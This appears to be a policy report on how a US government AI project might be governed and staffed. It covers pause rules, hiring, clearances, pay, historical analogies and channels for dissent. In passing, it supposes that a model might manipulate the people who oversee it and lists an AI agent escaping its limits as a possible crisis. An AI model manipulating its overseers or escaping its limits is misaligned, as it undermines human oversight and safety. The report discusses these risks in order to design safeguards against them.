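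For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a government system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Researchers with less urgent concerns could use a formal dissent process in which someone else argues their case to keep them anonymous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already sends such disputes to a three-person panel.

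The most radical feature is that any member of the technical staff could halt training immediately, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord. They would tell a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending a pause beyond the first hour would need approval from increasingly senior people, with the board having the final say. This would limit the damage a saboteur could do by abusing the power.

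The technical team would have to give the board a safety case before training starts, before a model is used inside the project, and at other set points. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. For comparison, nuclear regulators expect a reactor design to keep the chance of a major core meltdown below 1 in 10,000 per year.

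Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for a much more capable model. A project that followed the rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Supporters who want to beat China would find that very hard to accept, so the rules would come under the most pressure exactly when they mattered. For this reason, the paper recommends keeping the team that tracks China separate from the builders. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that exaggerated fears of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful.

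The board's independence is another weak point. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of that commission's members, Christopher Hanson. A board that can block a president's most important project would need much stronger protection from dismissal, and even a clear statute might not provide it if the courts let the president remove members at will.

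Limits on automated research would also be hard to enforce. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work. The project could hire more reviewers, let AI systems review one another, or slow down. Slowing down is the only simple option, but it would give up some of the speed the project was set up to gain.

### Which jobs would gain power

A state-run project would shift influence to the people working inside it. The program director would gain the most, with authority over money, computing power and hiring that officials currently share with several companies. The job would probably go to a political appointee or a senior military officer. Below the director, the person who divides the chips between research teams would have great influence over what the project builds.

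Security officers would gain nearly as much. Today a lab can hire whomever it likes for most of its work. In a state-run project, a security officer could keep out a brilliant researcher, stop two teams from sharing results, or end someone's career with a failed background check. Officers who understood the research would be especially valuable, because the project could lose its lead if a rule delayed every experiment by a week.

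The power of safety leads would depend on the project's rules. Under the Hastings-Woodhouse design, a mid-level safety researcher could stop a frontier training run, which no evaluator in government can do today. Without a board whose decisions are binding, the same researcher could only write memos to a director who had been ordered to move quickly.

| Staff | Likely change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
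| Program directors and chip allocators | Large gain | They control money, computing power and priorities |
| Security and counterintelligence officers | Large gain | They decide who gets in and who sees what |
| Safety leads inside the project | Gain if a board can enforce pauses | They see dangerous results first |
| Congressional staff with clearances on key committees | Some gain | The project needs money every year or special funding |
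| CAISI evaluators and other outside testers | Loss, unless the project recruits them | They lose their agreements with independent labs |
| Procurement lawyers who negotiate usage terms | Loss | Few separate suppliers remain to negotiate with |
| Export officials who restrict models | Loss | The project already controls release |
| Most civilian policy staff | Large loss | They can't see the work and don't approve it |

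Civilian policy staff would lose influence even if they kept their jobs. An official who now writes guidance on frontier models can read what the labs publish, test their products and call their employees. If the best model were kept in a secure facility, most officials would know only what the project told them. Some would still have plenty of work on older AI in hospitals, schools and benefit offices, but other people would make the decisions about frontier AI.

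Outside evaluators have a better chance of getting a role in the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing experts for the board from CAISI and from independent research groups such as METR, which tests frontier models. Staff at a national laboratory could work on verification without the strictest clearances, because that work would stay outside the core project and might involve other countries.

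For people who join the core, the project could be the most influential job of their lives and the hardest to leave. Aschenbrenner expects "reduced freedom to leave", constant monitoring and work in a secure room. Staff might be unable to publish their work or describe it to a future employer, and if the government had closed the private frontier labs, few other employers would remain.

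## How AI staff are hired, paid and cleared, and what happens when they leave

Every arrangement for government AI depends on people who understand frontier models, and most of them work outside the government. To join it, an engineer has to go through federal hiring, accept federal pay, deal with any company shares they hold and often wait for a security clearance.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, studied these obstacles in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025). To find out how quickly agencies could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency, it looked mainly at the fastest routes, which have still taken three to six months on average.

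### The routes in

Agencies ordinarily hire competitively, which means advertising a job, then assessing and ranking the applicants. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the ranking, though the agency may still have to advertise. A term appointment gives the job an end date but does little to speed up hiring.

Agencies can also borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). The agency and the home institution negotiate who pays, so an assignment can cost the government nothing. The law excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations like Anthropic. The home institution can end the assignment at any time, and a university might well want its expert back during a crisis.

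An agency can hire someone from a company as an expert or consultant. These appointees may give up their federal pay and keep their company salary, but they can't do the work of the agency's regular employees or fill in when staff are short. That restriction could be awkward at an office like CAISI, where regular employees evaluate models.

Schedule A, a group of exceptions to competitive hiring, has no general restriction of that kind. One exception covers any critical hiring need but allows at most 60 days of work a year. Others cover university faculty and industry exchanges. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can add exceptions without asking Congress, so Schedule A is probably the easiest hiring route to adapt for AI staff.

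Contractors can start quickly if the agency already has a suitable contract. Without one, choosing a vendor can take up to two years. Contractors can't direct federal employees or make the government's decisions. White House budget office guidance requires agencies to have staff who can evaluate a contractor's work and come up with alternatives, so an agency with no AI experts of its own can't rely on contractors alone.

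| Route | Typical wait | How long the work can last | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive hiring | Generally the slowest | Permanent or fixed term | Agency |
| Direct hire | Shorter, with no ranking stage | Permanent or fixed term | Agency |
| IPA loan | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Two years, plus up to two more | Agency, lender or both |
| Expert or consultant | Often months | Two years if more than half-time; renewable if less | Agency, or the outside employer |
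| Schedule A | Weeks to months | From 60 days a year to four years | Agency |
| Contractor | Weeks to two months under an existing contract | As long as the contract | Contractor |

These waits don't include a security clearance.

### Tech Force, the reserve and the fellowships

OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. OPM reviews applications centrally, and agencies choose from shared lists of candidates. The target was 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). But agencies didn't get their first lists, which covered software and data engineers, until that month, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026).

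By May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were working in June and about 500 by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). At the pace since June, roughly 90 new starters a month, Tech Force would reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year late.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director and a former venture capitalist, blamed a "heavyweight process" that moves more slowly than private hiring, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer cited the long gap between choosing people and getting them to work. Pete Waterman, who directs the FedRAMP cloud-security program, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference, which gives eligible veterans an advantage in federal hiring, had made Tech Force hiring difficult.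 FedScoop reported that the government temporarily put Waterman on leave over the post. His being put on leave may discourage other officials from describing such problems publicly.

Tech Force is still large compared with earlier programs. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the U.S. Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But OPM created Tech Force to modernize government technology in general, so its headcount overstates the number of people who work on frontier models.

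In June, the Pentagon and OPM launched War Force, a branch of Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* that it will recruit hundreds of engineers who know AI, machine learning, automation and data systems.

The focus on young recruits goes beyond Tech Force. In August, OPM told agencies that at least 33% of their hires from outside government should be early-career workers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). This makes sense for a workforce with few young people, but it will bring in few recruits who have already carried out a large training run.

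Horizon launched its AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June 2026 for people with more experience. Fellows work full-time on AI security in executive branch offices. Opportunity Desk lists cybersecurity, machine learning, biosecurity and China studies among the relevant backgrounds. Horizon's regular fellowship funds people moving into public service for one or two years in an agency, Congress or a think tank and pays $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, according to Rutgers. Its junior fellows can go only to think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

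In a June memorandum, Trump told OPM to create the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts. It is for people who don't want to leave their current jobs.

| Program | Places | People placed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force | 1,000 in the first cohort | About 500 by mid-November 2026 | Still hiring |
| Strategic Reserve | No number set | No public figure | Trump ordered it in June 2026 |
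| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | No number announced | No public figure | Horizon opened it in June 2026, with placements to start as soon as possible |

### Security clearances

A clearance has up to four stages:

1. The candidate submits paperwork, and officials do an initial review. If they find no problem, they may grant an interim clearance.
2. Investigators interview the candidate, along with relatives, friends, neighbors and past and present colleagues.
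3. Adjudicators apply national guidelines on matters such as drug use and foreign contacts.
4. For jobs that involve sensitive compartmented information, an especially protected category of intelligence, officials carry out a further review.

A Secret clearance usually takes several months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information takes at least six months and often a year or more. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that it isn't much use. Even someone who already has a clearance may wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it.

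Agencies apply the guidelines differently. Some tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook it after a few years. This matters for AI hiring because many candidates live in places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common, and some may not bother to apply.

The citizenship requirement excludes many more people. Noncitizens can't get a clearance, though agencies can sometimes give them limited access. In 2022, 59% of the AI-related doctorates that US institutions awarded went to noncitizens. Some of those graduates will become citizens later, but an agency recruiting for classified work can't consider most of them when they finish their degrees.

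### Company shares and other conflicts of interest

Criminal law bars federal employees from participating personally and substantially in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or a company with which they are negotiating a job. An engineer who owned Anthropic shares couldn't help evaluate Claude without selling them or getting a waiver. An evaluator who began job talks with OpenAI would have to stop working on its models.

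Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them over several years. The Office of Government Ethics warns that a conflict of interest can arise as soon as someone receives a grant of shares, before any vest. Regular federal employees also can't take outside pay for their government work. A lab that sped up vesting to help an engineer leaving for government could cause the engineer to break that rule.

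An agency can ease these rules by designating someone a special government employee. This status is separate from how the person is hired, and it applies to people the agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year, about half the working days. They may keep their full company salary even if the government also pays them. But the criminal rule on financial interests still applies, so an Anthropic researcher with this status would need a waiver to work on Claude.

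Most of these rules don't apply to contractor staff. Agencies must stop a contracting company from using its position to win later business unfairly, but they have less control over its employees' personal investments. That makes contractors easier to bring in, although an agency might rely on advice from people who have invested in a company they are assessing.

### A worked example of pay

Most federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. Kupor said most Tech Force recruits would enter at grade 13 or 14 and earn from about $130,000 to $195,000. MeriTalk's *OPM Launches US Tech Force to Recruit Early Career Talent* gave a range of $150,000 to $200,000. Experts and consultants can be paid at most the base rate for the top step of grade 15, which was about $163,000 in 2025.

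Suppose an engineer is choosing among a two-year Tech Force tour at $195,000, a national laboratory post at $220,000, and a frontier-lab job at $350,000 plus $1.6 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. Only the Tech Force salary comes from a real program. The other figures are illustrative assumptions, and actual offers could be very different.

| | Federal tour | National laboratory | Frontier lab |
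|---|---|---|---|
| Salary over two years | $390,000 | $440,000 | $700,000 |
| Shares vesting over two years | None | None | $800,000 |
| Total before tax | $390,000 | $440,000 | $1,500,000 |

By choosing the tour, the engineer gives up:

$1,500,000 − $390,000 = $1,110,000

Shares account for $800,000 of the gap, and their value is uncertain. If they became worthless, the gap would shrink to $310,000.

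An engineer who already works at a frontier lab may also have to sell their shares in the company to work on its models in government. If they sold $500,000 of shares they owned outright, they would receive the $500,000 but miss any later growth. The sale would have cost them $250,000 if the shares rose by half during the tour, and saved them the same amount if the shares fell by half.

The choice between the tour and the national laboratory would then depend more on the shares than on the $50,000 difference in salary. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so federal law generally wouldn't make the engineer sell the shares, though the laboratory might have its own rules.

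Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* proposes exempting national security AI jobs from the ordinary pay caps. Congress already lets the Pentagon pay its cyber staff outside the General Schedule. In the example, an extra $100,000 a year would close only 18% of the pay gap. It might still persuade someone already leaning toward public service, and it would help more with university researchers, who usually have no company shares to lose. The advocacy group also proposes that the government pay for graduate study in exchange for a period of service, which would reach people before the pay gap gets so wide.

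### Recruiting during an emergency

The Institute for Law & AI outlines seven possible AI crises, including attackers misusing a frontier model and an AI agent escaping its limits. The government has some experts who could respond, including at CAISI and the national laboratories, but their teams are small and already busy. The study found that clearances and conflict-of-interest rules are among the bottlenecks that would slow outside help.

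Government personnel offices are often short of staff and may not recognize a good AI researcher, especially one who has only a bachelor's degree. Agencies also recruit separately, so several could compete for the same few people. After an agency has chosen someone, it normally takes a few weeks to arrange a badge, a computer and access to its systems.

The other bottleneck is employers' willingness to lend staff, since a lab would need its security experts most during the same emergency in which the government wanted to borrow them. A lab whose model had caused the emergency might be more willing, because helping could limit the damage to its reputation. Officials would then have to decide how far to rely on that lab's staff to find out what went wrong.

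The study proposes six remedies:

- an inventory of the AI security experts each agency already has;
- a national reserve of vetted and cleared outside experts;
- contracts that agencies can activate or redirect in a crisis;
- a new hiring authority for AI security experts, or a change in the law to allow loans from companies;
- faster clearances and more consistent rules on past drug use;
- more recruiters who understand AI.

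The reserve is the only one of these that might be enough on its own. Its members would keep their normal jobs, get security clearances in advance and train together regularly. In a crisis they would serve as special government employees, with job protection like that of military reservists. Basing the reserve in the White House could give it prestige, but the White House has little capacity to hire people, and a new president might lose interest. The reserve could also be based in the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST.

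Trump's memorandum ordered a similar reserve seven months after the study. Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that the memorandum doesn't explain how officials will create it. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that the reserve has no dedicated money and no law to protect it from the next administration. Money matters most at the start, because the reserve will save time only if someone pays to clear its members before they are needed.

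### Limits after departure

Former federal employees may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter that involved particular parties and in which they took a substantial personal part as officials. An official who negotiated OpenAI's contract could take a job at OpenAI but couldn't represent the company before the government on that contract. This rule wouldn't stop them from lobbying on an unrelated contract.

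The ban also applies to special government employees, even those who served only a few weeks. People on IPA loans also can't advise their home institution in connection with their government work. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology tells its staff that if they work substantially on a matter as special government employees, they can't work on the same matter when they return. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the university may be overcautious, but a professor who wants to study the same models afterward has good reason to ask about the restrictions before accepting a government position.

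The ban is on representing others, so it doesn't stop a former evaluator from publishing unclassified methods. Former staff must still keep classified information secret, which probably restricts those who worked in intelligence much more than the lobbying rule does.

### Staff losses

The federal government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, mainly because of the administration's drive to shrink the workforce, Federal News Network reported. Tech Force, by comparison, had put about 500 people to work by November 2026. Most of the employees who left weren't technologists, so these totals don't show how much AI expertise the government lost.

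The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its staff in the year before June 2026 and was on its third acting director by then, according to Horizon. That month's executive order gave the agency more to do. Some AI staff had also recently left the small Office of the National Cyber Director.

OPM has shrunk by a third too, and in July it was seeking further cuts (Heckman 2026, *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*). It now has a much smaller staff to run Tech Force and create the reserve, which may be part of the reason for the delays.

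Agency totals don't show how many of the people who left worked on AI, or how many left because of cuts rather than for better pay. The public data may also be getting worse. *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website* (Heckman, 2026) reports that OPM took two workforce dashboards offline around the start of December 2026 while it reviewed the underlying data.

### From advising on AI to building it

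The fastest routes into government suit advisers, such as a company researcher who can help an agency for a few weeks, keep their salary and return to the same job. Building a model takes a full-time team for years, and several of these rules are much harder to accept for that kind of work.

Because of the 130-day limit, a company engineer who spends the whole year on a government model can't be a special government employee and would normally have to give up their company salary. An agency with its own team of model builders couldn't use expert appointments to add more people doing the same work. IPA loans can last long enough, but they exclude the companies that employ most people with frontier training experience.

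Hiring a leader is even harder. Borrowed staff and outside experts may lead a project but can't supervise federal employees, and contractors can't direct federal employees at all. The head of a federal model-building team would therefore normally have to be a regular employee on federal pay, although that person would probably have the most lucrative outside offers.

Conflicts of interest would also be harder to avoid. An adviser who owns OpenAI shares can stay out of decisions about OpenAI and still be useful on other subjects. A government model might compete with every lab's products or depend on one lab's technology, so a shareholder helping to build it would find it much harder to stay out of decisions that affected their shares.

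A five-year project can accommodate a six-month hiring delay more easily than an emergency response can. The citizenship rule is a bigger problem for such a project than in an emergency, because a project that needs hundreds of researchers can't rely on the few who are both available and eligible.

Pay and shares would therefore probably be the biggest obstacles for a federal team doing unclassified work. National laboratories avoid much of that problem because contractors employ their scientists and set their pay. For a classified project, citizenship and clearance requirements would be harder to get around, even with a contractor, because contractor staff need clearances too.

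## What gives government staff influence over AI, and what takes it away

An expert who gets through federal hiring may still have little say over AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, even fairly junior staff can make a big difference, because politicians don't have time to master every subject and rely on people they trust. This is true in some offices, but in others even careful memos from the same expert could go unread.

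### Five sources of influence

Legal authority is the power to make a decision that other people must follow even if they dislike it. A contracting officer can sign contracts for an agency, for example, and the NSA's director can decide whether to apply the "covered" label. But this authority extends only to what a law, regulation or delegation lists, and a superior can often take over the decision.

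Secretaries and presidents act on the information that reaches them, so a staff member who cuts a long test report down to one page helps choose what they worry about. The staff member loses this influence once the official has another way to learn the same facts.

Technical knowledge gives staff the most influence when a decision depends on a question their superiors can't answer, such as whether a jailbreak unlocks any new capability. But a secretary who can't follow the argument has to judge the expert instead, and may prefer a confident one who already agrees with the policy.

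Access to decision-makers lets staff make their case before officials make up their minds. 80,000 Hours notes that officials often settle matters in informal conversations, and that it helps to be likable and trusted as well as right. Political appointees usually have more access than civil servants. Access depends on a relationship, so staff can lose it when either person changes jobs.

Staff have leverage when their superiors think they might leave and would struggle to replace them. An engineer with three job offers can easily leave, but threatening to do so gives them no leverage if a contractor could take over the work the next day. Resigning ends this leverage, unless the person can then explain their reasons in public.

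| Source | Government buys | Government tests | Government builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Contracting officers and lawyers can shape one agency's terms | Little: most findings are advice | Great for project leaders, slight for everyone else |
| Control of information | Weak, because the company knows how it trained the model | Strong, because testers see unreleased models | Strong inside the project, but secrecy limits whom staff may tell |
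| Technical knowledge | Helps staff reject bad terms and weak products | Essential for judging results | Essential, but many colleagues have it too |
| Access | Depends on the agency's head | Grows during a scare | Close for a few leaders |
| Option to leave | Good: agencies, law firms and labs are hiring | Good: labs and testing companies are hiring | Poor if the project has absorbed the labs |

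The government gains control as it moves from buying AI to building it, but an individual employee may have the most influence when the government tests AI, because a tester has information that superiors need and can still work elsewhere. In a state-run project, the same person would know more but have less say and fewer other job options. National laboratories are a partial exception, since their scientists build models while universities and companies compete to hire them.

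### The Franck Report

By spring 1945, scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had finished most of their part of the Manhattan Project and had time to think about what would follow. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, set up a committee on the bomb's political and social effects. Its seven members included Leo Szilard, Glenn Seaborg and the chair, James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Nazi Germany.

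Their report, dated June 11, argued that secrecy couldn't protect an American monopoly for more than a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. A surprise attack on Japan would therefore bring only a short advantage, while starting an arms race and destroying the trust that international control of the bomb required. The committee wanted the United States to first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

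Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Compton left it with Stimson's office, along with a note in which he objected that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. It is unclear whether Stimson ever read the report. His Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. On June 16 the committee's four scientific advisers, including Compton, wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and five days later the committee reaffirmed its recommendation. Szilard then collected about 70 signatures on a petition, which didn't reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

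Franck's group had plenty of technical knowledge, and its forecast proved right when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but it had very little else to give it influence. Its members didn't know the military's plans, so officials could treat their advice as uninformed. Their access to officials depended on a superior who disagreed with them. They also couldn't stop the project by leaving, because the bomb was nearly ready. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb program, and the work continued without him.

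The scientists had more influence once they could speak publicly. After the war, many of them lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a strong role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

An evaluator in a secret AI project could easily end up in Franck's position, as could any tester whose findings reach senior leaders through one manager. Most current AI work is more open, and outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale. Franck's group had about eight weeks to influence one decision. AI involves a long series of release decisions, so an adviser who loses one argument may be taken more seriously the next time if the advice proves right.

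### The hearing that ended Oppenheimer's clearance

Robert Oppenheimer had far better access than Franck. After the war he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled the committee. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its chairman by then was Lewis Strauss, an old opponent of his.

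The charges against Oppenheimer combined his past ties to Communists, many of which officials had known about for years, with his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers, who couldn't see some of the documents the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer used against him. The board found him loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed 4–1 on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to end. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

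Strauss could have let Oppenheimer's contract run out. Revoking his clearance instead did much more damage, because it cut him off from secret information and from useful conversation with everyone who worked on it. It also showed other advisers that they might be punished for unwelcome advice.

Agencies still have this power. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review the merits of a clearance decision. Congress has since made it illegal to revoke a clearance as punishment for whistleblowing, but the law gives less protection to an employee who only gave advice that a superior disliked. The anticommunism of 1954 was unusual, so the hearing is better evidence of what an agency can do to an adviser than of what it normally does. For AI staff, the danger depends mainly on how much of their work is classified.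 A CAISI evaluator who does unclassified work could keep doing much of the job after losing a clearance, but an NSA analyst couldn't.

### One agency to promote and regulate nuclear power

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The commission separated its regulatory staff from its development staff in 1961, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both.

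The conflict was clearest over emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The commission issued interim safety rules anyway and opened hearings on them in 1972. Under questioning, some of its own experts, including laboratory scientists, testified that the evidence for the rules was weak. The commission's reactor development division controlled the money for safety research. It strongly favored a new type of reactor, which left less money for studying the reactors that utilities were already building.

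In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. Regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons work went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. One reason was the conflict of interest between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The other was the 1973 oil embargo, which made President Nixon and Congress want a single agency for all energy research. Many of the same people moved to the new regulator, so habits didn't change at once. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived.

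The Commerce Department has a similar mix of duties today. It promotes American technology abroad while testing models and restricting exports. The Energy Department would have the same mix if its laboratories took over more model testing while the Genesis Mission relied on tools and credits from the companies whose models they tested. A tester there could find a serious fault in a product that the department's program needed.

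The comparison overstates CAISI's power, because the old commission could refuse to license a reactor and CAISI has no such power over AI models. It also leaves out the risk that regulators who work apart from builders will lose touch with the technology. Congress gave the nuclear regulator its own research office partly for this reason. A separate AI regulator would need its own computing power and enough good engineers to use it, which would be hard to fund on a budget close to CAISI's $10 million a year.

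### NASA engineers after the Space Shuttle

NASA owned the Space Shuttle. Contractors built it and did much of the daily work, but NASA's engineers set detailed specifications, approved changes and ran the missions. After the last flight in 2011, the agency bought seats on Russian spacecraft while it paid American companies to develop replacements. In September 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. The companies would own and operate their capsules and sell rides to NASA.

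NASA's engineers went from directing a design to judging someone else's. They wrote safety requirements, studied the companies' test data and decided whether each capsule was fit to carry astronauts. The companies had more freedom in how they met the requirements, and NASA had fewer chances to make them change a part just because its own engineers would have built it differently.

NASA also had to choose which contractor to watch more closely. In December 2019, software errors kept Boeing's Starliner capsule from reaching the space station on an uncrewed test flight. NASA managers later said they had paid more attention to SpaceX, whose methods were less familiar to them, and should have had more people watching Boeing's software.

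The new arrangement worked better in 2024, when several of Starliner's thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Boeing believed the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA wasn't convinced, so it sent Starliner back empty and brought the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule the following March. Starliner landed without trouble, but that doesn't show NASA's decision was wrong, because the risk may still have been too high to take with astronauts aboard.

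NASA's engineers could overrule Boeing because the agency was responsible for the astronauts, its contract gave it the data and the final say, and it had a second supplier. Many of its people had also spent years flying the Shuttle, so they knew which questions to ask. Some of that experience also made them attractive to companies. William Gerstenmaier, who had led human spaceflight at NASA, went to work for SpaceX in 2020.

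An agency that buys AI can copy some of this by demanding test data, keeping a second model ready and accepting only models that pass its own tests. But it has much less bargaining power than NASA had. NASA paid for most of the capsules' development and was their main customer, while frontier labs have millions of other users and don't need federal approval to sell to them. NASA could also spend years certifying a design that would change slowly, but a lab may replace a model within months. And the government has never had a generation of engineers who trained frontier models, so it can't draw on that experience when testing a company's product.

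### How classification narrows the debate

Classification limits debate because only people with a clearance can see the evidence, and they usually see only what their own work requires. So two cleared experts may disagree because each has seen only part of the evidence, and neither can ask an outside specialist to settle the question.

In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, AI policy writer Anton Leicht writes that once important information becomes secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and security to handle AI. Outsiders can't test this claim because the evidence is secret too. More work then moves to those agencies, which increases their advantage. The classified benchmark in the June testing order could easily start this process.

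The government has good reasons to keep some of the material secret. A published cyber benchmark could show attackers which techniques work, and developers could train models to pass it. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish what the test measures, how reliable it is and how often officials have used it to ask for a delay. Outsiders could then criticize the method without seeing the dangerous parts, and staff who doubted it would have outside allies.

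Secrecy may soon cover ordinary work as well. In spring 2026 the administration laid out plans to make all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information (McKenzie 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). That term could include much that isn't classified, such as an internal argument over whether a model is ready for use in a benefits office.

### Which channels for dissent remain

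Staff who disagree with a decision can go to an inspector general, Congress or the officials who enforce whistleblower law. None of these can normally reverse a decision about a model, but each can make a warning harder to ignore.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can demand their agency's records and report to Congress, and many of their staff are cleared to investigate secret programs. They have become much weaker since 2024. Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, and in 2025 the administration held up money for the council that coordinates their work (Newhouse 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). Their offices are producing fewer reports, and the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that the average office in a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024 (Newhouse 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer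 oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*).

A 1998 law gives intelligence staff a way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The employee takes it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. An NSA analyst could use this process to report that officials had lied to Congress about a model test. It would be less useful to an analyst who merely thought the threshold for a covered model was too high, because the law excludes differences of opinion about policy.

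Congressional committees can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and withhold funding. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January, so committees will probably question the administration much more. The White House prepared for this in mid-November by requiring agency staff to get its approval before they testify, according to *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress* (Caputo, 2026).

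On November 20 Trump extended the controls to companies. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reports that federal contractors and subcontractors must now tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold whatever officials say is covered by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some internal communications confidential. A company that refuses could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones. *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that a company that obeys the president could face contempt proceedings if Congress issues a subpoena.

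This matters a lot for AI because private companies hold so much of the evidence. A congressional committee could once quietly ask a lab what changes officials had requested before a release. Now any lab with a federal contract would have to warn the White House first. The order also seems to cover the contractors that run most of the national laboratories. Courts may limit the order, since Congress can challenge a claim of privilege, but a lawsuit could easily take longer than the model's useful life.

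Whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to the public. A separate law covers many contractors' employees, and an executive order can't repeal it. Someone who reveals classified information to a journalist generally gets no protection, however serious the danger, so cleared staff have to use official channels. Those channels changed in 2026 for senior career officials in policy posts.

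### Removing career officials from policy posts

Most established civil servants are entitled to notice and a chance to reply before an agency fires them, and they can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board afterward. On June 3, the day after the order on AI testing, Trump removed these rights from about 8,000 employees by moving their jobs into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, so agencies can now fire them at will. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* applies the category to career jobs that involve making policy, influencing it or doing confidential work.

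*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts more than 4,800 affected positions in 54 agencies. Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce have the most, and all but Health and Human Services have major duties in federal AI policy. Kupor, the personnel director, said 97% of the positions are at grade 15 or above, the top of the ordinary pay scale. Defense One's *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds* (2026) reports that the list includes chief information officers, program managers, agency lawyers and people who help write regulations. Many of the posts deal with purchasing, budgets and personnel.

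A typical Tech Force engineer or junior evaluator is therefore unlikely to be on the list, but the boss who decides whether to pass along a bad test result may well be. The list could also grow, since the administration first expected to move about 50,000 employees. Bednar thinks it started with senior managers to improve its chances in the lawsuits against the policy.

Affected employees can still sue in federal district court for discrimination or retaliation, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). But they can no longer take a whistleblower retaliation claim to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates from outside the employee's agency. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that each agency must set up its own process instead.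 An official who reported that a department had hidden a failed AI test would therefore depend on that department for protection.

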